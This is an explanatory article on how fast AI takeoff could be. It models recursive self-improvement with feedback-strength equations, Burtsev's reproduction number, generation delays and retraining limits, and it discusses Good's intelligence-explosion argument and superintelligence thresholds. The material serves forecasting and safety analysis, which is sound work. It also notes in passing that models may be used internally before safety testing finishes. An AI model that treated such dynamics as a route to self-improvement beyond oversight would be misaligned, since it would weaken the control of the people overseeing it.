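# How the speed of AI takeoff depends on how much each model improves its successor

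## How one AI model helps to build the next, and what takeoff means

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them. A takeoff that lasts months is fast, and one that lasts many years is slow. The speed depends in large part on a loop in which AI developers use their current models to help build the next ones. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports on a workshop where experts discussed how far this loop could go. They agreed that the leading companies already use AI to speed up AI research, but disagreed on whether progress would then accelerate or level off.

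One turn of the loop is a *model generation*. It begins when a developer starts work on a model and ends when the developer starts using that model to develop the next one, its *successor*. A generation can end without a public release, since CSET notes that companies often use a new model internally before anyone outside can.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts with many small experiments. Researchers test ideas about the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its internal numbers (its *weights*), and the text to train it on. Many of these ideas fail, and some help a small model but not a large one. So the team trains small models with and without each change, retests the helpful changes on larger models, and uses *scaling laws* to estimate the results at full size. Scaling laws are fitted curves that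 relate a model's error to the data and computation used to train it.

Developers use a lot of *experimental compute*, which is computation for trying out ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90 percent went into training that did not directly shape the weights of any public product.

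Meanwhile, other staff assemble the data. They collect web pages, books and computer code, remove duplicates and junk, and buy material from firms whose contractors write and grade answers. Existing models already help with this work, because they can sort good pages from bad and write new training text. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that AI is already producing better training data for its successors.

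The large training run comes next. The model works through trillions of fragments of text, predicting each one from those before it, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The computation used in this run is the model's *training compute*. An existing model can help beforehand by writing faster code for the chips, but only up to a limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if such code already runs at half the theoretical maximum speed, improving it can at most double its speed.

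After the run, the model predicts text very well but is still a poor assistant. *Post-training* makes it useful. Engineers first train it on examples of good answers and then apply *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The checker can be a set of automatic tests for a programming task, and is often another model for an essay. Older models can also write the tasks and the example answers, so a good predecessor can replace much of the human labour at this stage.

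The developer evaluates the model throughout this process, using *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of problems with known answers, and tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Based on the results, the developer releases the model, uses it internally or goes back a step. The failures it finds give it ideas for the next generation.

The inputs described so far are computation, data, human engineering and existing models. Existing models can save a researcher hours of programming at almost any stage, but they reduce the number of chips needed only when a person or a model finds a way to get the same result with less computation.

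Researchers call this kind of saving a gain in *algorithmic efficiency*, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If last year's training method needed 100 units of computation and this year's gets the same result from 25, efficiency has quadrupled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an average of about 2.5 times a year. A developer that doubles its efficiency is in much the same position as one that doubles its chips, and researchers multiply the two together and call the product *effective compute*.

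### Two yardsticks for capability

A model's *capability level* is how well it performs on a stated measure at a given time. Arguments about takeoff often use two such measures.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. A single benchmark is only useful for comparing models for a short time, because new models soon get nearly everything on it right. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, which puts old and new models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

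The ECI's weakness is that its units are a convention. Cunningham and colleagues define "capability" in their equations as the exponential of the ECI score. With that definition, 1 percent more training compute brings about 6.5 percent more capability. The 6.5 is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output that a 1 percent change in an input causes. In index points, the same estimate means that ten times the compute adds about 15 points. If they had divided the index by ten before taking the exponential, the elasticity would have been 0.65, though the models would be the same. They acknowledge in a footnote that its size depends on the normalisation. So the ECI can rank models and show a trend, but "twice as capable" has no meaning on it until somebody picks a unit.

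The other measure is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. METR pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success. It describes the difficulty of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as how long an agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

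The 50 percent success rate that defines a time horizon can combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the time horizons of the newest models. Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that it fails. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the set. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The results also depend more on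 the analyst's choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how fixing one statistical mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less. This makes it harder to tell whether progress is accelerating, because the newest measurements, which would show any acceleration, are the least reliable.

### Good's argument

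The idea that machines could improve machines until they leave people behind goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Most of the essay concerns the brain, and how to take some of the magic out of it. The famous argument takes up three sentences, and its steps are these:

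1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

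Many quotations stop there, but Good's sentence goes on to add the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes this part. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

The first three steps are nearly true by definition. The fourth is the weak one, because it leaves open how much better each machine is than its maker. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but each gain is half the one before: 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. The machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the premise that Good left out. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in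 the intelligence of the systems it can design. This is an empirical claim and could be false. Cunningham and colleagues give two ways it could fail. Good ideas may become harder to find, or the loop may stall for lack of an input that the machines cannot supply.

Good's argument also doesn't specify how long each improvement would take. A machine could design a far better one in an afternoon, but building the chips for it could then take three years.

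The loop can begin before any model is ultraintelligent, because a model that is good at programming and mediocre at everything else can still shorten the work on its successor.

### Sudden and gradual takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that takeoff will be sudden. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the reaction's growth depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. If the number is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is slightly above one, the reaction grows at a pace people can follow, and if it is well above one, the reaction explodes. He thinks AI self-improvement would be like the explosive case, partly because human evolution did not need ever more effort for each large gain in intelligence. Another reason is that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in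 faster brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software or take over more computers without waiting for a new factory.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the standard case for the gradual view in 2018. As Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) summarise it in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, before it does so dramatically, and the world will see the effects of each step before the next. Yudkowsky does not accept this inference, arguing that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet.

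Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom mean different things by "slow" takeoff, which has caused a lot of confusion. For Christiano, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling is growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than any on record. Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls takeoff slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months to years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Sarma and colleagues observe that these definitions can conflict, because capability could rise quickly inside a laboratory while the economy has hardly changed. They also describe another camp, which expects limits in hardware, data or theory to put a decade or more between AI that can do all AI research and superintelligence. Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters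 behind the scenario *AI 2027*, would like people to rely less on the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff, which *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* calls very unclear concepts.

The camps are also less firm than their labels suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, the leading gradualist, still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. More recently, a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* wrote that Christiano had put slow takeoff, by his own definition, at only 40 percent. That figure is second-hand, so it deserves limited weight.

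### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The phrase that usually goes with all this is *recursive self-improvement*, and people use it for at least three different things.

Some people use "recursive improvement" to mean any feedback in which a technology contributes to its own improvement. AI clearly does this, but so do most technologies. For example, engineers design new computers on old ones, and nobody calls that an explosion. Genewein and colleagues use the phrase in roughly this wide sense when they count AI-made training data as a form of recursive improvement.

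Others mean that AI has taken over all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between research that is *automatable* and research that is *automated*. Research is automatable once AI, working on its own, can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. It is automated only when companies hand the work over to AI. Regulation or slow adoption might keep people in their jobs long after AI could do them.

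The most demanding sense is *self-sustaining acceleration*: progress keeps speeding up even when human labour and computing stop growing. This is the sense that bears on the speed of takeoff, and the other two do not guarantee it. A laboratory with no human researchers left could still slow down year after year, if each improvement were enough harder to find than the last. It also works the other way round. Progress could feed on itself for a while with people still doing part of the research, provided the models' share of the work had a strong enough effect. (Economists keep "intelligence explosion" for something stricter still, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. No physical system will do that, though one might follow the same curve for long enough to matter.)

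### Two developers with equally able models

Suppose two developers, North and South, have models with the same ECI score and time horizon. North's model could still triple its researchers' output while South's increases output by a fifth, because an index like ECI combines many kinds of ability. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that help to find better algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. North's model may be very good at running experiments, and South's at medicine and law.

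North probably goes less than three times faster. Suppose North and South each used to take twelve months per generation, including six months of training runs and other waiting that no assistant can shorten. North's remaining six months shrink to two and South's to five, so North now needs eight months per generation and South needs eleven. If both get most of their gains from buying more chips, the gap in what they achieve per year could be even smaller.

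North may not be accelerating, either. If its next model also triples what researchers get done, and so does the one after that, then every generation takes eight months. North would be faster than South, but its pace would be constant. To speed up, North needs each model to be a better research assistant than the last, by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the research. To forecast progress at North and South, we would want to know three things that their equal scores don't measure: how much of each improvement carries over into the successor, how long a generation takes, and how much of the progress comes from the models rather than from chips, data and engineers.

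## Capability level and feedback strength

North can speed up only if its models outpace the growing difficulty of research. Economists have had an equation for that difficulty since 1995, and two papers from September 2026 add the models' contribution to that equation.

### The research equation

In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, a fixed number of researchers improves technology at a constant rate, and doubling the number of researchers doubles that rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of industrialised economies does not fit this prediction. In Jones's model, research still drives growth, but the long-run rate depends on factors outside research, such as growth in the population that supplies researchers.

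Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the equation in a form that works for a single technology as well as for a whole economy. For AI, let A be algorithmic efficiency and R research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

The constant θ (theta) only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding, because research is hard to split up among many people at once. At λ = 0.5, a developer needs four times the effort to double the growth rate. The exponent β (beta) accounts for hardening, which means further progress takes more effort as efficiency rises. At β = 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once efficiency has quadrupled. Romer's model is the special case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so neither effect occurs.

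The *return to research* is λ divided by β. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both exponents are 0.5, the return is 1, and effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate of efficiency constant. If β is above zero, that growth rate falls over time for a team of fixed size, however large the team is.

The equation is easier to reason with than to estimate from data. Erdil and colleagues warn that often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Progress is also less smooth than the equation implies. The efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, rose gradually between 2013 and 2024, except for a jump in 2020, when its developers added neural networks.

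### Adding the models

In Jones's model, the researchers are people, and their number comes from outside the equation. Cunningham and colleagues let AI models supply part of the research effort, so that effort depends on how good the algorithms already are. They describe this dependence with two elasticities, κ (kappa) and ρ (rho). An elasticity is the exponent in a power law. One percent more algorithmic efficiency brings κ percent more capability from the same training compute, and 1 percent more capability brings ρ percent more research effort.

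Now follow a 1 percent rise in efficiency around the loop. Capability rises by κ percent, so research effort rises by ρκ percent, which raises the growth rate of efficiency by λρκ percent. Meanwhile the remaining research has become harder, and this lowers the growth rate by β percent. The growth rate ends up higher than it started if λρκ is larger than β. Dividing the gain by the loss gives the *feedback strength*:

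feedback strength = (λ ÷ β) × ρ × κ

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that this number exceeds 1. Take λ = β = 0.5 and κ = 2, and hold staff and chips fixed:

- If ρ is 0.4, the strength is 0.8. The growth rate drops by about a fifth each time efficiency grows tenfold, so progress continues but fades.
- If ρ is 0.5, the strength is exactly 1 and the growth rate stays constant.
- If ρ is 0.6, the strength is 1.2. The growth rate rises by about a quarter with every tenfold gain in efficiency, so progress accelerates.

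The feedback strength does not depend on the units used to measure capability. For example, dividing the Epoch Capabilities Index by ten would make κ ten times smaller and ρ ten times larger, so the strength would stay the same.

Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition as a sum. Existing efficiency affects the discovery of further efficiency directly, with elasticity 1 − β, and through the models, with elasticity λρκ. Acceleration sustains itself if these elasticities add up to more than 1. In the three cases above, the sums are 0.9, 1 and 1.1. The sum generally differs from the feedback strength, but both are always on the same side of 1 if β is positive.

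The formula assumes that ideas get harder to find for AI in the same way as for people. It would fail for an AI that found every easy improvement in a week and then stalled. The formula also assumes that computing power stays fixed. In practice, better models bring in money, which developers spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues add terms for such economic loops, and the total can then exceed 1 even if the loop through the algorithms does not. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

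The elasticities will not stay constant either. At a constant strength of 1.2, a developer that started with one doubling of efficiency a year would reach infinite efficiency in about 14 years. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a famous 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth in this way and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The growth was real at the time, but the conditions behind it changed. A feedback strength above 1 describes growth now and for some way ahead, but it doesn't determine how long that growth will keep accelerating.

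### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches nearly the same condition from the mathematics of stability. The idea is close to Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. Burtsev imagines a small extra improvement in a model's research ability and works out whether later generations amplify it or damp it down. The answer depends on a *reproduction number*:

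reproduction number = realised gain ÷ hardening

Hardening is the rate at which direct progress becomes less productive as capability advances. The realised gain is the boost that a better model gives to later research, multiplied by the fraction of that boost that reaches the successor, which Burtsev calls operational closure. Ideas that fail evaluation or are never tested contribute nothing. Operational closure does not measure how autonomous the AI is. A laboratory where people quickly check and adopt the AI's ideas could have a higher fraction than a fully automated one where most of the AI's ideas fail testing.

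The reproduction number and the feedback strength are the same quantity if we measure capability as x, the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. The speed at which x rises is the growth rate of A, the left-hand side of the Jones equation. Each unit of x lowers the logarithm of that growth rate by β, which is Burtsev's hardening, and raises it by λρκ through the models, which is the realised gain. Dividing the gain by the hardening gives λρκ ÷ β, as before.

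Burtsev also includes a delay between an improvement and the better research it leads to. The delay affects how fast an improvement grows or fades, but it doesn't move the threshold. The overall speed of research doesn't move it either in Burtsev's basic model. A laboratory that doubles its budget makes gains sooner, but research also gets harder sooner, so the balance between the two stays the same.

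### An extra doubling over ten generations

Suppose North hires more researchers and keeps them, and that without help from AI they would eventually put its algorithmic efficiency one doubling ahead of where it would have been. If AI helps with the research, that extra doubling also produces better models, which help find further improvements. At a feedback strength of 0.8, the first round of feedback adds another 0.8 of a doubling, the next adds 0.64, and so on. The table counts one round per generation.

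| Generation | Added at strength 0.8 | Total so far | Added at strength 1.2 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.8 | 1.20 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.4 | 1.44 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 3.0 | 1.73 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.7 | 2.49 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.6 | 6.19 | 32.2 |

At a feedback strength of 0.8, the total approaches 5 doublings but never exceeds it. For any strength below 1, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − strength), so a strength of 0.9 would give 10 doublings and 0.95 would give 20. At 1.2 the total grows without limit, and the tenth generation alone adds about 6 times as much as the original improvement.

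Feedback below the threshold can therefore still increase efficiency a lot. North gets five doublings from work that would have produced one without feedback, so its efficiency rises 32-fold instead of twofold. The multiplier is also very sensitive to feedback strength near 1. An economist who estimated the strength at 0.9, give or take 0.1, could not tell a fivefold multiplier from the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

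### One starting point, five takeoffs

Burtsev starts every run of the model at the same capability and varies only the potential gain, which is the boost to research if none of it is wasted. Capability is measured from 0, today's level, to 1, the most that the current research paradigm can deliver. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, so the interval between them corresponds to takeoff. In every run, an improvement takes half a year to feed back into research.

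| Potential gain | Highest feedback strength | Years to first threshold | Years to second threshold | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The interval between the two thresholds shrinks from 72 years to less than six months, a factor of 160, while the time to the first threshold shrinks by a factor of about five. Feedback has longer to compound before AI reaches the second threshold. People who roughly agree on when AI will match human experts could therefore disagree widely about how quickly it will improve after that.

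Even a feedback strength that never exceeds 0.18 brings the second threshold forward by 22 years. In the run with a gain of 3, the strength is above 1 for a while but drops back below 1 well before the developers reach the first threshold. They keep the lead they gained in that period, and the interval is 12 years instead of 72. The run with the highest gain is the only one in which they cross both thresholds while the strength is still above 1.

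The parameters are illustrative, as Burtsev says. Nobody has estimated the gain directly, and the 24 years in the first row come from expert surveys, which Burtsev used only to set a time scale. The 72 years in that row also depend heavily on the threshold for superintelligence. Progress without feedback becomes very slow near the ceiling, so lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 would cut the interval to 32 years. The table shows how much the gain alone can lengthen or shorten a takeoff, but it doesn't help determine which row applies to us.

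Feedback between companies can also push them above the threshold of 1, even if neither would exceed it alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at North leads to a further 0.7 units at North and 0.4 at South, which reads North's papers and hires its staff, and that South's improvements have the same effects on itself and North. Alone, each company is well below the threshold. But if both improve by one unit, each then gains 0.7 units from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's, for a total of 1.1.

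Burtsev's scenarios include a version of this with three developers. When they share freely, the interval between the thresholds is 2.8 years, even though their research effort is a fifth lower than in the reference run. When their laboratories are closed and effort is at the reference level, the interval is 6.1 years. These parameters are also illustrative, but a regulator who measured feedback strength at each company separately could miss an industry-wide acceleration.

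### Good's missing premise

An intelligence explosion requires a feedback strength above 1, and none of Good's premises in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* establishes that. We can grant his claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, although testing the design would also require chips. In the Jones equation, this claim implies only that the growth rate is above zero, which was already true with human researchers.

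Suppose machines better than any human researcher arrive and immediately raise research effort a hundredfold. With λ and β at 0.5, the pace rises tenfold, from one doubling of efficiency a year to ten. If later machines add nothing to research effort, the feedback strength is zero, and the growing difficulty of finding improvements brings the pace back down to one doubling a year after about two and a half years. Efficiency has grown a hundredfold by then, but this is a temporary burst of progress rather than the explosion Good expected such a machine to cause.

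If the strength is 0.8, the pace still falls from the first day, so this isn't an explosion either. But it falls so slowly that efficiency grows a thousandfold in the first 17 months, and would grow ten-billion-fold before the pace returned to normal, if there is that much efficiency to find. Good was wrong to say "unquestionably", but disproving the explosion does not establish a slow takeoff. *rebooting the singularity*, a post announcing a paper written with Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, similarly distinguishes between strong and weak forms of the hypothesis. It argues that the weak form is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend.

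Philosophers have argued mostly about a premise missing from Good's argument, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the proportionality thesis. He restates Good's argument as an induction in which every machine can build a successor that is better by at least some fixed ratio, so enough steps lead to superintelligence. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the thesis, but expects a 10 percent gain in ability to yield more than 10 percent in the next generation. As evidence, he cites Alan Turing, whose small advantage in design ability over an average person seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

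Thorstad replies that Turing is a single data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Some of Turing's contemporaries were also more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example conflates intelligence with skill at designing computers. Thorstad seems right about Turing, because we can't estimate the feedback strength in the 2020s from one success in 1940s computing.

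Thorstad's positive case is that research gets harder as the easier discoveries are made, just as fishing in a pond gets slower once the easiest fish are caught. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept to Moore's law, a doubling of transistors every two years, only because the industry spent more money and hired more people. The number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems, not in the people working on them, so artificial researchers would face it too.

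All of this is good evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that the feedback strength is below 1, because β is only the denominator of that fraction. Semiconductor research became eighteen times harder, yet Moore's law held because the industry hired enough people to compensate. The main question is whether AI models can supply the extra research effort themselves. The history of chips and drugs cannot settle this, because those products did little of the research in their industries.

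The condition becomes simple if AI does all the research and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, even if the models get no smarter, so ρκ is 1 and the feedback strength equals the return to research, λ ÷ β.

One commenter on *rebooting the singularity* challenged this one-for-one assumption, objecting that copies of an AI are identical, whereas each new human colleague brings different training and ideas. The post's author replied with the hypothetical example of Ava, a talented researcher whom a laboratory can duplicate at will. Her copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, while a laboratory that hires ordinary people has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter accepted that a few Avas would be worth having but thought a whole company of them would all have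 the same blind spots. If the commenter is right and doubling efficiency raises effective effort by only about 40 percent, then ρκ is 0.5, and the return to research would have to exceed 2 for acceleration to sustain itself.

### How the level helps to set the strength

Capability level and feedback strength are, in principle, separate quantities. Chalmers points out that the loop could start with a system far below human level, if that system could design a significantly better one and its successors could do the same. He adds that humans are the clearest example of a system with that capacity, and that it isn't obvious anything less intelligent has it.

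The level matters in practice because a developer can hand over some research tasks only to a model above a certain ability. Suppose a project takes 100 hours: 50 to write code, 30 to run and check experiments, and 20 to decide what to try. A model that can't write working code saves no time, and neither does a somewhat better one that still can't. Once a model can do all the coding instantly, the project takes 50 hours and output doubles. Further improvement saves no more time until a model can also run and check the experiments instantly, which cuts the project to 20 hours and raises output to five times its original level.

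The benefit of a given improvement therefore depends on how capable the model already is. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't quantify the difference, but the claim is hard to dispute, because neither early model could write a useful program and so the step between them saved researchers no programming time. Burtsev builds the same effect into the scenarios. At today's capability, half of the potential gain reaches the successor, and this fraction rises towards 1 as models improve.

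Feedback can weaken as the capability level rises. In Burtsev's runs, its strength peaks about a fifth of the way along the scale, well before the first threshold, because research then gets harder faster than the surviving fraction rises. A new paradigm, or any discovery that opens up research nobody had thought of, could raise the ceiling and start another episode, so the strength could go above and below 1 several times.

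Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for feedback to weaken, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI is good at improving only the second. A tenfold improvement to the second process reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and another tenfold improvement reduces it only to 50.5. However good the AI becomes at improving the second process, total efficiency can never more than double unless somebody also improves the first. The feedback looks strong early in the spurt, when each improvement to the second process saves a large share of the total computation, but it fades later even though the models are more capable.

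### Speed is a poor guide to strength

Because developers keep adding people and chips, AI could progress very fast without any self-amplification. Suppose the return to research is 1 and a developer doubles the human and computing part of its research effort every year. Without feedback, efficiency settles into one doubling a year. With a feedback strength of 0.5 it settles into two doublings a year, and with 0.8 into five, which is a 32-fold gain. That would look like an explosion to almost anybody, but the pace is constant and would start to fade as soon as the developer stopped adding people and chips.

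Burtsev shows that the growth rate of a small extra improvement passes smoothly through zero as the reproduction number rises past 1. Such an improvement therefore fades very slowly just below the threshold and grows very slowly just above it. These two cases would be almost impossible to tell apart on a graph of benchmark scores, particularly with error bars as wide as those on the time horizons of recent models.

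Burtsev concludes that the slope of a capability curve cannot settle the question, and that researchers need to estimate the gain and the hardening over several successive generations. The telltale sign would be each step in research ability producing the next more effectively. At a strength of 1.05, an improvement grows by at most 5 percent per generation. After five generations its effect is 28 percent larger, which ordinary variation between models could hide, and it takes 14 generations to double. If a generation takes a year, nobody would notice the growth for a long time, but if it takes a month, the effect doubles in little more than a year.

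## How long a generation takes

The speed of progress is the gain per generation divided by the time a generation takes. A developer that gains 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in a year-long generation moves as fast as one that gains 3 points every three months. But the second developer has an advantage, because it can use each gain in its research within months instead of waiting a year.

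### What fills the time

In early 2025, the main training run was a fairly small part of a generation. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), put it at about three months, while one to two years passed between frontier releases. If the stages ran one after another, removing the training run would have shortened a generation by at most a quarter. Much of the remaining time went into finding improvements worth including in the run.

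Post-training used to be much shorter than the main run, but it is getting longer as developers rely on it for more of a model's abilities. It is harder for outsiders to estimate how long evaluation and safety testing take. Developers can test unfinished versions, but they have to run the last checks on the final model. A company can shorten the delay from testing by letting its own researchers use the model before the tests are over, but those researchers would then be using a model that nobody has fully checked.

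The company's researchers can also take a while to adopt a new model. OpenAI released its coding agent Codex in 2025, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes 2026 as the year when the company's own staff began using such agents widely.

These proportions would change if AI made research much faster. Suppose a generation takes twelve months, with nine months of research and three of training. If research became ten times faster, the nine months would shrink to about four weeks, but the generation would still take almost four months. Training would then take up about three quarters of that time, and the developer would complete generations only about three times as fast as before.

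### The limit that delay sets

Burtsev works out how much such waiting matters. The delay in the model includes evaluation, training and deployment. However much research a developer does, the effect of an extra improvement cannot grow faster than this:

highest growth rate = ln(feedback strength) ÷ delay

Each trip around the loop multiplies the improvement by at most the feedback strength (Burtsev's reproduction number) and takes at least as long as the delay. The extra lead that an improvement creates, as distinct from capability itself, can therefore grow no faster than the natural logarithm of the strength divided by the delay. At a strength of 1.5, the logarithm is about 0.405, so a half-year delay limits growth to about 0.81 per year, a doubling time of about 10 months. With a three-month delay, the doubling time is about 5 months.

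How close a developer comes to this limit depends on its current research speed. The table uses Burtsev's equation with a strength of 1.5, a hardening exponent β of 0.5, and a constant underlying pace.

| Doublings of efficiency per year | Doubling time of the lead, six-month delay | Doubling time of the lead, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 months | 54 months |
| 10 | 15.8 months | 10.5 months |
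| 100 | 10.8 months | 5.7 months |
| No limit | 10.3 months | 5.1 months |

At one doubling a year, halving the delay makes little difference. At a hundred doublings a year, it nearly halves the doubling time, while even unlimited further research would save less than a month. So the delay matters little while progress is slow, but is one of the main factors in a fast takeoff. Raising the feedback strength also helps, but an increase from 1.5 to 2.25 improves the limit only as much as halving the delay.

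A short delay doesn't make up for weak feedback, either. In Burtsev's scenarios, the closed laboratories have a delay of 0.3 years and the ones that share freely have 0.5, yet the closed ones take twice as long to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. (Burtsev chose these delays as plausible values and did not measure them.)

A minimum generation time also rules out the infinite efficiency that the equations reach at a constant feedback strength above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, explains that only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Efficiency could become infinite in that period only if generation times shrank towards zero fast enough to keep their total finite. Generations lasting a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total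 still grows without limit.

The paper illustrates the explosive case with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take 45 months. After that, the speed doubles every three months, so it grows 16-fold a year, but the growth rate no longer rises.

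*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers it quite plausible that growth would speed up while generations get shorter, settle into a faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and level off when the room for improvement runs out. These limits would not make the takeoff safe or manageable. The paper notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

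### Training from scratch

The best-known argument that generations will stay long is based on training time. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating if AI did all AI research and the stock of chips stayed fixed. One obstacle is that a model may only be able to design a successor that is better by a limited amount, and training that successor may take months in a large data centre. Brilliant AI researchers would then spend most of their time waiting for training to finish.

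Eth and Davidson think this would probably delay a software-driven takeoff without preventing it, because developers could shorten the training runs. If a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times more efficient, they could use a factor of 3 to finish in 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. The successor would then get a tenfold increase in effective compute instead of a thirtyfold one.

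Davidson's note for Forethought estimates how much this trade slows progress. Without retraining, the central guess is that software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it takes six doublings, only 20 percent more, because developers use one of them to halve the length of the training run. In a very aggressive scenario, where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so it slows the fastest takeoffs the most. These estimates assume that developers can finish a training run sooner by spreading it over more chips.

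A spreadsheet model in the same note gives a much larger delay. It assumes that AI suddenly takes over all the research, that software progress becomes about ten times faster than in 2025, and that the first training run still lasts 100 days. In one version, capability reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it, or 10 months if the first run lasts 30 days. Capability can't actually reach infinity, so the ratios are more useful than the times themselves. Retraining makes the takeoff two to three times as long.

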